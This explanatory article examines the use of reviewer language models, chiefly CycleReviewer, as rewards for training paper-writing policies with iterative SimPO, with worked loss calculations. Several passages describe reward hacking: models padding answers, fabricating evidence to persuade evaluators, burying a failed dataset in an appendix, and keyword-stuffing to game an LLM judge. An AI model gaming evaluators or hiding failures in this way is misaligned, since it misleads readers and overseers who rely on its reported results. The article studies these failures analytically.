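# Simulated Peer Review as a Training Reward: What Reviewer Models Can Teach and Where They Mislead

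## Reviewer models, reward models and preference pairs

A reviewer model is a language model that reads a research paper and writes a peer review with comments and numerical scores, as human reviewers do. Most work on these models aims to help with peer review itself, but their scores can also be used to train a second model that writes papers. The writing model produces several drafts, the reviewer model scores them, and training shifts the writing model toward whatever scored well. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives *CycleResearcher*, by Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), as the example of this second use. Whether the papers improve along with their scores depends on what the scores measure, and reviewer models learn to score from published conference reviews.

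### What a conference reviewer fills in

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each ICLR submission typically has three to five reviewers, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025). Each reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions, and gives several numerical scores.

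NeurIPS's *2024 Reviewer Guidelines* (2024) define those numbers. Reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Soundness covers the methods and whether the evidence supports the central claims. Presentation covers the writing and how well the paper places itself among earlier work, and contribution covers the importance and originality of the work as a whole. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 to 10 and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. ICLR asked for the same set of scores in 2024 and 2025 but allowed only six values for the overall score. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) includes the wording of those six values.

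| Overall score | ICLR, 2024 and 2025 | NeurIPS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Strong accept, to be highlighted | Award quality |
| 9 | (not available) | Very strong accept |
| 8 | Accept, good paper | Strong accept |
| 7 | (not available) | Accept |
| 6 | Marginally above the threshold | Weak accept |
| 5 | Marginally below the threshold | Borderline accept |
| 4 | (not available) | Borderline reject |
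| 3 | Reject, not good enough | Reject |
| 2 | (not available) | Strong reject |
| 1 | Strong reject | Very strong reject |

A 5 therefore leans toward rejection at one conference and toward acceptance at the other. The forms also change from year to year. ICLR switched to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for 2026. NeurIPS moved to a six-point overall scale in 2025, according to Joanne, a CSPaper forum user. NeurIPS (2026) now asks reviewers about quality, clarity, significance and originality. Anyone who pools reviews across venues or years to train a reviewer model has to convert the scores first.

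Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, fitted a function from criterion scores to overall scores on ICLR 2026 reviews, assuming only that a higher criterion score never lowers the overall one. Contribution was by far the strongest predictor of the overall score, though soundness and presentation also counted. A reviewer model that learns the same weighting will probably reward an apparent gain in contribution more than an equal gain in soundness. This is a little awkward, since soundness is the criterion most closely tied to whether the results hold.

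The scores also don't decide whether a paper is accepted. Authors answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers may revise their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who handles a batch of submissions, then writes a meta-review that summarizes the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR's 2024 guide tells area chairs that senior area chairs and program chairs will also take part in the decision. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program".

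### Policies, reward models and two drafts of one paper

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that training changes. Here it writes papers or, in some experiments, research ideas or plans. A reward model takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number R(x, y), the score that determines which outputs training favors.

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they use the reward model to score answers the language model generates, and update the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

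Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, divide reward models into discriminative models, which output only a score, and generative models, which write a critique and then a score that software extracts from the text. A reviewer model used as a reward is generative. In the direct comparisons they collected, generative reward models often picked better answers than discriminative ones built on the same base model, but took more compute to run. Most of those comparisons come from mathematics, science questions and code, where somebody can check the answer, so they are weak evidence about how well generative reward models judge papers.

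An invented example shows how a reviewer model's scores can train a policy. The policy receives a topic and a list of references and writes two drafts of the same paper. Both drafts propose the same method for training image classifiers faster and report the same four experiments. Draft A's abstract states that the method helped on three datasets and hurt on the fourth. Draft B has a much clearer introduction but mentions the fourth dataset only in an appendix. The reviewer model gives A a 5.2 and B a 6.1.

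Those two drafts now form a preference pair, meaning two outputs for the same prompt, one labeled better and one worse. Training on the pair makes the policy more likely to write like B and less likely to write like A. The label records only which draft scored higher, not the 0.9-point gap or the reason for it. B may have won because of its introduction, which is a real improvement, or because it hid the bad result, but training pushes the policy toward both behaviors.

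Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without any training. The policy writes N drafts, say sixteen, and the user keeps the one the reviewer model scores highest. This is also called rejection sampling, especially when developers then fine-tune the policy on the drafts they kept.

A reviewer model and an ordinary RLHF reward model learn from different kinds of human judgment. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ on prompt x as σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a larger difference in reward means a more confident preference. Human peer reviewers instead give absolute scores to different papers on different topics. A model trained on those scores must then choose between two drafts on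 one topic, where the differences may be far smaller than those in its training data.

### Why use a review as a reward

For many tasks, developers don't need a learned reward. They can run a program against unit tests or compare a mathematics answer with the known solution. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks need an accessible right answer. Research papers don't have one. A computer can run the code behind a paper, but no test suite checks whether the question was worth asking or whether the experiment supports the conclusion.

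Human reviewers can judge such things, but slowly. For ICLR 2024, authors submitted by September 28, 2023, received reviews on November 10 and learned the decision on January 15. Reviewing also takes many people. In its retrospective on that year's conference, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, and 5,355 accepted papers (27.4%). A training run may need thousands of new drafts scored in every round, and no conference could supply the reviewers for that. A reviewer model can score a draft as soon as the policy has written it.

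The third attraction is data. ICLR is one of the few venues that publish the whole review process under a license that permits reuse, and it includes rejected papers. Kargaran and colleagues gathered more than 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025 alone. The rejected papers matter a good deal because a reviewer model trained mostly on successes would get little practice at recognizing failure. NeurIPS, by contrast, published reviews of accepted papers in 2024 but let authors choose whether to release reviews of rejected ones.

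### Predicted score, panel score and scientific worth

Three quantities are easy to run together:

- The predicted panel score is the number that the reviewer model outputs.
- The actual panel score is the average that human reviewers would give the same text.
- Scientific worth is whether the paper's claims are true and whether other people can build on them.

Training against a reviewer model raises the predicted panel score, but people want an automated researcher to produce scientifically worthwhile work. The actual panel score, which the model predicts and which serves as a proxy for scientific worth, gets most of the attention because it is the only one of the three with a public record.

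Researchers can test a model by comparing its predicted panel scores with the actual ones on papers whose reviews it has not seen. But the actual scores can change. In Kargaran and colleagues' ICLR 2025 data, the mean review score rose from 4.78 before the rebuttal to 5.15 after it, and the public site displays only the final version. A model trained on the public scores is therefore predicting the outcome of a discussion that is not in the paper. The 2026 scores are different because ICLR reset them to their pre-rebuttal values after reviewers' identities leaked. Scores also depend on who reviews the paper. Kitch and Shah estimate, under a simplified model of the process, that nearly 16% of ICLR 2026 decisions would change if all reviewers weighed the criteria alike.

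The gap between a panel score and a paper's scientific worth is harder to measure, and probably more important. Reviewers mostly judge the text. ICLR tells them in its 2026 guide that they need not read the supplementary material. On the NeurIPS confidence scale, a reviewer can be "fairly confident", level 3 of 5, without having checked the mathematics carefully. Some reviewers presumably run submitted code, since NeurIPS warns those who plan to do so about security, but the review form does not require them to repeat an experiment. Replication, where it happens, usually comes long after the scores are final.

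Conferences have to catch some problems, such as invented references, by means other than review scores. Many ICLR 2026 submissions cited documents that do not exist. The organizers ran software that looked up every reference, had at least three people examine each flagged paper, and rejected the confirmed cases outright.

A reviewer model is further removed from the research than the panel is. It predicts how readers would react to a text, and it has no access to the experiments or to later attempts to replicate them. This may do little harm for papers by human authors. Most of them did run their experiments, so an impressive table in the training data usually reflects real results. But a policy that writes papers can produce such a table without running any experiments. If the numbers are plausible, the reviewer model's input contains nothing that distinguishes them from real ones.

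### How a reward goes wrong

Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". A model can hack such a reward by raising it without improving what it was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues collect cases of reward hacking from other tasks, including models that padded their answers because the reward model scored long answers higher, and models that fabricated evidence to persuade an evaluator. Moving the failed dataset to an appendix would also count, if that was what earned Draft B its extra points. Reward hacking can happen without any training. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others in which one model repeatedly revised its output after another model judged it, and the judge's score kept rising while the true quality fell.

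Overoptimization means selecting or training so hard on an imperfect score that true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. The term refers to this pattern, whereas reward hacking refers to a behavior. Score and quality usually rise together at first, because the easiest ways to raise a decent proxy score are real improvements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the pattern by optimizing against one reward model and using a stronger one as a stand-in for true quality. The gap between the two models' scores grew predictably with the strength of optimization, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Best-of-N selection carries the same risk as N grows.

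Repeating the process in rounds helps if the reward model is retrained between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization decreased with each round as retrained reward models came closer to the simulated truth, though the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. A fixed reviewer model would not be corrected in this way.

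The reward score cannot be used to detect its own failures, so a held-out reviewer must also judge the outputs. This reviewer is a human panel or a separate model that never serves as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats held-out human judgments as necessary for evaluating any system trained on such a score.

A miscalibrated reviewer model gives scores that are systematically too high, too low or too close together compared with human scores, but it may still rank papers correctly.

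Studies of reviewer models report their agreement with humans in several ways:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the model's score and the human score, ignoring its direction.
- Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences, so that one large miss costs more than several small ones.
- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, either in value or in rank order alone.
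- The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

These measures can disagree badly. In a hypothetical example, human reviewers score three papers 4, 5 and 6, and the conference accepts only the last. One reviewer model gives them 7, 8 and 9. Its mean absolute error is 3, which is very large on a ten-point scale, yet its correlation with the human scores and its AUC are both 1. Another reviewer model gives every paper a 5. Its mean absolute error is only about 0.67, but it cannot produce any preference pairs.

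## How an iterative SimPO loop learns from a simulated reviewer

Weng and colleagues presented CycleResearcher at ICLR 2025. A policy of the same name writes machine learning papers, and a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, scores them. Training runs in repeated rounds and uses SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which learns from preference pairs.

### One dataset for reviewing and one for writing

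Weng and colleagues created CycleReviewer by fine-tuning Mistral-Large-2, an open language model with 123 billion parameters, on Review-5k. This dataset contains 4,991 ICLR 2024 submissions with more than 16,000 reviews, including comments and scores, and a meta-review for each paper. The researchers used 4,189 papers for training and 782 for testing, which leaves 20 unaccounted for. On the test papers, CycleReviewer's scores were closer to the panel average than a single human reviewer's were.

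The policy learned to write from Research-14k, which contains only accepted papers, published between 2022 and 2024 at conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS. After filtering, 12,696 papers remained for training and 802 for testing, and all the test papers are later than the training papers. The input for each example is the list of works the paper cites, with their abstracts. The output is the paper, interleaved with an outline that Mistral-Large-2 extracted from it. The outputs average about 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

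Weng and colleagues first trained policies with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters to predict the next token of real papers. This ordinary supervised training took about a month on 32 H100 processors, according to their conference slides. The policies could therefore produce something that looked like an accepted paper before CycleReviewer scored any drafts.

### One round of training

Each round has five steps:

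1. The policy receives reference lists as prompts. Weng and colleagues collected 4,152 recent machine learning papers from the preprint site arXiv and threw away everything except the references.
2. It writes three papers for each list, alternating between outline and text. The motivation and main idea come first, then the title, abstract, introduction and method, then the experiments, and finally the analysis and conclusion.
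3. CycleReviewer reads each complete paper and simulates a panel of referees, beginning with the harshest and ending with the kindest. A simulated senior reviewer then recommends acceptance or rejection. The paper's reward is the average of the referees' overall scores.
4. The highest-scored of the three papers becomes the winner of a preference pair and the lowest-scored becomes the loser. Training ignores the middle one.
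5. The policy trains on these pairs for one pass, and the updated policy writes the papers for the next round.

To limit overfitting, each round uses only a third of the full dataset, or about 1,384 pairs.

During training, the policy doesn't run the experiments in step 2. Real experiments would have been far too slow, so Weng and colleagues had it invent every result that CycleReviewer scores.

The three drafts, sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.4, are probably very similar. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), the paper that introduced the method, used 0.8 and five answers per prompt to generate its own pairs. A low temperature keeps a long paper coherent, but it also leaves smaller differences between drafts for the reviewer model to judge.

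The order of the referees in step 3 is meant to produce a range of opinions, since a model asked for several reviews might otherwise repeat the same one. But a single model writes all the reviews, one after another, so they are not independent in the way that human reviewers' are. If the model gets a method wrong, even the kindest referee's review will probably contain the same error, and averaging won't remove it.

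New drafts in every round keep the training data close to what the policy currently writes. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar loop on grade-school mathematics problems. Two rounds brought accuracy to 78.0%, while one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. The gains then shrank quickly, with accuracy reaching 81.1% after the third round and 81.6% after the fourth. Pang and colleagues labeled their pairs by checking answers against known solutions, so the labels were as reliable in round four as in round one. CycleReviewer's labels may get worse over the rounds, because the reviewer stays fixed while the policy's papers change. Weng and colleagues identify this mismatch as a reward hacking risk and propose updating both models together in future work.

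### From DPO to SimPO

SimPO is a modified version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the usual objective of RLHF. That objective asks for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

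Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes text y in response to prompt x. When averaged over the policy's own outputs, the second term is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The reference model keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

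This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward texts. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible text. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

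The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both drafts in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a loss that software can compute directly from the winner y_w and the loser y_l:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training lowers this loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser, with both measured against the reference model. The formula contains no separate reward model. For CycleResearcher, CycleReviewer has already chosen which draft is y_w before the loss is computed.

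SimPO removes π_ref and makes two other changes:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The symbol |y| is the number of tokens in y, so the objective now uses each draft's average log-probability per token. The margin γ is the lead the winning draft should have over the losing one.

#### What dropping the reference model saves and costs

Weng and colleagues say they chose SimPO over DPO to reduce computation. DPO has to run every draft through the reference model as well as the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, puts the memory saved by dropping the reference model at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a reference copy of the largest CycleResearcher would need about 246 gigabytes, more than three H100 processors can hold.

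The measured savings are smaller than this suggests. Meng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model and found that SimPO cut running time by roughly 20% and peak memory per processor by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the software ran the reference model separately from the training step.

The drawback is that the SimPO loss has no term that explicitly keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in their well-tuned runs, and the policies stayed reasonably close to their starting points, but the researchers warn that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking. They trained on a fixed set of pairs, whereas CycleResearcher generates new ones in every round.

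Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give some reason to worry about that difference. They show that the core of SimPO follows from the DPO derivation if a bonus for varied output (entropy) replaces the KL term. Length normalization and the margin are practical additions. They then trained summarization models with that entropy bonus online, on the models' own fresh outputs. At 2.8 billion parameters, every such run overoptimized and failed to beat the model it started from, while training with a KL term stayed stable at a higher learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that a fixed dataset and a margin protect SimPO when it runs offline. An iterative loop partly gives up the protection of a fixed dataset. But they did not test iterative SimPO, and their models were small, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

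#### What length normalization, β and γ do

Log-probabilities are negative and add up over tokens. At an average of −1 per token, a 10,000-token paper totals −10,000 and a 12,000-token paper totals −12,000. If the longer paper wins, a loss based on totals has to raise its probability a great deal just to offset its length. Dividing each total by the paper's length in tokens, |y|, gives both papers −1.

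When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, their models wrote long, repetitive text. In one setting, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

The average log-probability also matches how a model generates text more closely than the DPO reward does. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model's own reward ranked correctly, the model still gave the losing answer a higher average log-probability than the winning one.

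The scale β sets how much a given difference per token matters. Unlike in DPO, it does not control the distance from a reference model, so its values are not comparable between the two methods. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, while they searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

The margin γ keeps training pushing the likelihoods of the two drafts apart after the winner has become the more likely one. In the SimPO experiments, models trained with a larger margin were better at ranking unseen pairs, but the quality of their generated text first rose and then fell as the margin grew. The SimPO paper suggests values between 0.5 and 1.5.

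### The loss for one pair

Weng and colleagues don't give β, γ or the number of rounds when they describe the training. The following example uses β = 2 and γ = 1, which Meng and colleagues chose for one of their Llama 3 models. Suppose the policy gives the winning draft an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the losing draft −1.1.

The scaled values are 2 × (−1.0) = −2.0 for the winner and 2 × (−1.1) = −2.2 for the loser. The winner's value is 0.2 higher. Subtracting the margin leaves −0.8, and σ(−0.8) is about 0.31. The loss is −log(0.31), or about 1.17.

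The size of the update depends on a weight, σ(0.8), which is about 0.69. The gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters, raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, both multiplied by β and this weight and divided by the draft's length. The weight shrinks as the winner pulls ahead:

| Winner, average per token | Loser, average per token | Scaled lead minus margin | Loss | Weight |
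|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The policy ranks the pair incorrectly in the first row and correctly in the second, yet the weights are similar. With these settings, the winner's average log-probability per token must exceed the loser's by 0.5 to cover the margin. When the same policy writes both drafts from the same references, the gap usually starts much smaller than that, so nearly every pair produces a strong update at first.

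CycleReviewer's scores determine which draft is the winner, but they don't appear in this calculation. If it scored the two drafts 5.3 and 5.2, the first would be the winner, the loss would be 1.17 and the weight would be 0.69. Scores of 7.5 and 4.5 would give the same winner, loss and weight. A gap of 0.1, which could easily be noise, therefore changes the policy as much as a gap of 3 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *AlphaDPO*, criticize SimPO for using the same margin for every pair, however strong the preference.

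Small gaps between drafts' average scores are probably common. If one of four simulated referees changes its score from 5 to 6, the average rises by 0.25, which is enough to decide which draft wins.

### What the log-likelihood term protects

The SimPO loss depends only on the difference between the two drafts' average log-probabilities, so it can fall while both drafts become less likely. In the worked example, if the winner's average drops from −1.0 to −1.2 and the loser's from −1.1 to −2.2, the scaled lead rises to 2.0 and the loss falls from 1.17 to 0.31. The policy is now less likely to write the winning paper, and the lost probability has moved to other text that CycleReviewer never scored.

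Pang and colleagues observed this with DPO, where the log-probability of correct solutions fell during training even as the gap between correct and incorrect ones grew. They added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which penalizes the policy when the correct solution becomes less probable. With this term, the probabilities of correct solutions rose, and accuracy after one round was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% without it.

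The NLL term alone would not have been enough. When Pang and colleagues trained only on the winning solutions, the losing ones also became more likely, presumably because they were so similar to the winners. The preference loss separates winners from losers, and the NLL term keeps the winners probable.

Weng and colleagues adopted the same idea:

L = L_SimPO − λ log π(y_w|x)

The weight λ balances the two parts. Without the NLL term, their policy produced repetitive text and serious errors.

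Pang and colleagues divide their NLL term by the length of the solution, but the formula in the CycleResearcher paper, oddly, uses the sum over all tokens. For a 10,000-token draft with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, that sum is 10,000, while the preference loss is 1.17. With λ = 1, the value Pang and colleagues used, the policy would learn almost nothing except to imitate the winning drafts. Either λ was very small or the code does divide by length.

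The NLL term also doesn't replace the reference model, which pulls the policy back toward its starting point whatever the reviewer model prefers. The NLL term trains the policy on the drafts that the reviewer model preferred, in effect adding a little rejection sampling to each round. This keeps the text fluent, but if a draft won because of an invented result, the term makes that result more likely too.

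### What the training signal leaves out

CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper, listing strengths and weaknesses and scoring soundness, presentation and contribution separately. The policy update uses none of this feedback, including specific criticisms such as a missing baseline in the second experiment.

The update spreads this one comparison over every token. In the worked example, it pushes up the log-probability of each token in a 10,000-token winning draft with a strength of 2 × 0.69 / 10,000, or about 0.00014. Each token in a wrong equation gets the same push as each token in the well-argued introduction that persuaded the referees.

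Where two drafts share the same opening, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel, so the update mostly affects the passages that differ. Accidental differences also tend to average out over many pairs, since a wrong equation will turn up in losing drafts as well as winning ones, but consistent mistakes by the reviewer model will not. The policy learns the features that regularly accompany higher scores, whether or not they caused those scores.

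#### The end of the paper is missing

Memory limits made the problem worse. During preference training, Weng and colleagues cut the end off any text longer than 18,000 tokens for the 12-billion-parameter policy, or 10,000 tokens for the two larger ones. The papers in Research-14k average 28,000 tokens. If the policies' drafts are about as long, the smallest policy trained on a little under two-thirds of a typical draft and the larger ones on just over a third.

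Weng and colleagues do not specify whether the limit includes the prompt. If it does, a list of 40 references with 200-token abstracts would use 8,000 tokens, and the larger policies would have trained on little more than the opening of each paper.

CycleReviewer, however, scored the complete paper. Suppose two drafts have equally good introductions and methods, but one wins because its experiments, which come after the cut, include a proper comparison with earlier work. The update makes the winner's introduction more likely and the loser's less likely, although the introductions didn't affect the result. It doesn't directly reinforce the comparison that earned the higher score. The late sections still change, because the same parameters generate the whole paper, but not toward what made the winner's experiments better.

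Cutting off the end of a paper probably biases the training toward framing, because it keeps the title, abstract, introduction and motivation but removes the section where the results and usually the limitations appear.

#### Length preferences in the labels

Length normalization adjusts the loss for length, but it doesn't remove any length bias in the labels. If CycleReviewer tends to give longer papers higher scores, the winners will be longer on average, and the policy will learn to write longer papers. Meng and colleagues found little sign that SimPO exploited length in their tests, but its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were still up to 26% longer than DPO's.

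Truncation changes how a length preference could work here, because the decision to end the paper usually comes after the cutoff, where the update cannot act on it directly. The update can still change the early outline, and an outline that lists six experiments leads to a longer paper than one that lists three.

### Methods that use the size of the score

Online methods have the policy write new outputs throughout training. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores all of them. Each answer then receives an advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives as:

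advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The standard version also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model.

GRPO is often described as using the size of the reward, but the division by the standard deviation removes much of that information. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a version that subtracts the mean and stops there. The difference shows up in three invented groups of drafts:

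| Scores of drafts A, B and C | SimPO label | Standard GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00, 5.05, 5.10 | C beats A | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 |
| 4.0, 5.5, 7.0 | C beats A | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.5, 0, 1.5 |
| 5.0, 5.1, 8.0 | C beats A | −0.74, −0.67, 1.41 | −1.03, −0.93, 1.97 |

SimPO treats all three groups alike and ignores draft B. Standard GRPO uses B and accounts for C standing out in the third group, but it treats a spread of 0.1 points the same as a spread of 3. Only the version without the division gives the near-tie a small update. According to Lambert, however, that version gives less weight to difficult questions that the model only occasionally answers correctly.

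When rewards are only right or wrong, the two families of methods are nearly equivalent. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, GRPO and DPO then update the model using the same differences between good and bad answers but weight those differences differently.

In its usual setup, GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as Lambert notes. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a variant called process supervision, which rewards intermediate steps separately. For papers, this would mean scoring each section as the policy finishes it, but CycleReviewer scores only complete papers.

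Lanchantin and colleagues compared the methods by training an 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using scores from a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 53.2% of comparisons when trained on a fixed set of answers and 83.1% when trained on new answers at every update. It still won 81.6% when the model generating the answers was refreshed only every ten updates. GRPO won 75.2%. Training on fresh answers mattered far more than whether the method learned from preference pairs or from the size of the scores.

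CycleResearcher's rounds fall between the fixed and the fully online versions. If preference training used the same batch size of 16 as supervised training, a round of 1,384 pairs would take about 87 updates. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, refreshing every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing at every update. A fully online version would therefore probably gain little, and it would have to generate papers of perhaps 28,000 tokens throughout training.

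## Which reviewer errors survive in preference training: the theory

A preference pair records only which of two drafts scored higher, so an error in the reviewer model's scores affects a SimPO loop only if it changes that order. The policy learns from the error only if it favors the same kind of draft in many pairs.

One way to separate the errors is to treat a draft's score as a sum:

score = quality + leniency + noise + w × style

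Quality means scientific worth, on the same scale as the score. Leniency is a constant, and noise is random. Style measures some feature of the writing, such as how confident the abstract sounds, and w is the number of points the reviewer model adds per unit of style. A blind spot is a part of quality that the score does not include.

### What each error does to a pair

Constant leniency cancels out when two drafts are compared. If the reviewer model adds two points to every score, Draft A's 5.2 becomes 7.2 and Draft B's 6.1 becomes 8.1, so B is still preferred. Leniency toward a whole topic also cancels out, because both drafts answer the same prompt.

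Leniency does distort any rule that uses a fixed threshold. A developer who fine-tunes on every draft scored above 6 would include many that deserve a 4. One who stops training when the drafts score as well as accepted papers would stop too early.

If random noise flips the labels on 30% of the roughly 1,384 pairs in one of CycleResearcher's rounds, about 415 pairs push the policy the wrong way and 969 push it the right way. The net push is about 40% of what perfect labels would give, ignoring the unequal weights that SimPO puts on pairs. The flips follow no pattern in the text, so more pairs make up for them. Random noise therefore mostly wastes data, though replacing that data takes a lot of compute at 28,000 tokens a draft.

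Some of the damage can carry over between rounds. In iterative DPO, the policy from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that a bias from noisy labels then passes into the next round's objective and may grow. SimPO has no reference model, but each round still starts from the policy trained on the last round's labels.

A reviewer's consistent preference for a stylistic feature is worse than random noise because the policy can learn it. If the reviewer favors confident abstracts, they win slightly more often than they should in every batch, and more data reinforces the bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that rewrote a prompt to raise the score a language-model judge gave to written explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer wrapped every explanation in a boilerplate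 preamble full of them. This raised the scores without adding any meaning.

A blind spot in the reviewer model gives the policy no signal in either direction. If the reviewer model doesn't notice when a paper leaves out a failed dataset, no preference pair favors reporting it, and nothing stops the policy from drifting. In practice the policy probably drifts away from the neglected quality, because that quality often conflicts with something the reviewer model does reward. Leaving out the failed dataset makes an abstract cleaner and more impressive, so a reviewer model that rewards clean results and misses omissions steadily pushes the policy to omit failures.

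### How often the label is right

Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal across drafts, so that each follows a bell curve and they rise together in a straight line with some scatter. Call their correlation r. If someone picks two drafts at random, the probability that the higher-scored one is better is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The preference label is right half the time at r = 0 and always at r = 1. At a correlation of 0.4, which many people would call respectable, it is right only 63% of the time.

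CycleResearcher's loop does somewhat better than this because it generates three drafts and uses only the highest-scored and lowest-scored ones. Under the same assumptions, the highest-scored draft is better than the lowest-scored with probability 1/2 + 3 arcsin(r/2)/π, or 69% at r = 0.4.

The same correlation, r, determines how much best-of-N selection improves quality. The best of 100 normally distributed scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score, and the expected quality of that draft is about 2.5r standard deviations above average quality.

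| Correlation r | Right label, random pair | Right label, best against worst of three | Quality gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 60% | 0.5 standard deviations |
| 0.4 | 63% | 69% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 79% | 1.5 |

Generating more drafts is a poor substitute for a better reviewer model. If reviewer scores correlate with quality at r = 0.4, choosing the top-scoring of 100 drafts improves quality by 1.0 standard deviation. With 10,000 drafts, the top score is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the quality gain rises to about 1.5. Improving r to 0.6 produces about the same gain with only 100 drafts.

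#### Two reviewer models with the same correlation

These formulas give the same results whether a reviewer model's errors are random or come from a consistent preference. Suppose two reviewer models both have r = 0.5. The first adds random noise to quality. The second has no noise but adds points for a confident tone, which is unrelated to quality among the policy's first drafts. Both label random pairs correctly 67% of the time and do equally well at picking the best of 100 drafts.

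The two reviewer models have different effects in training. With r = 0.5, the error has three times the variance of quality, so in the second reviewer model tone moves the score about 1.7 times as much as quality does. A policy trained on that model's labels would probably learn to sound confident faster than it learned anything else. It could also end up writing far more confidently than any of the first drafts, and nobody has checked whether tone is still harmless at that level. A study that reports only a correlation can't show which of the two reviewer models it tested.

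#### Why r may be lower among three drafts

Training depends on the correlation among drafts of the same paper, but researchers usually measure correlation across a whole conference, where excellent papers are easy to tell from hopeless ones.

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across the conference and the reviewer model's error has a standard deviation of 1.33, the correlation r between its scores and quality is 0.6. If quality varies only a third as much among three drafts and the errors stay the same size, r falls to 0.24. A label that prefers the highest-scored draft to the lowest-scored one is then right 62% of the time instead of 79%.

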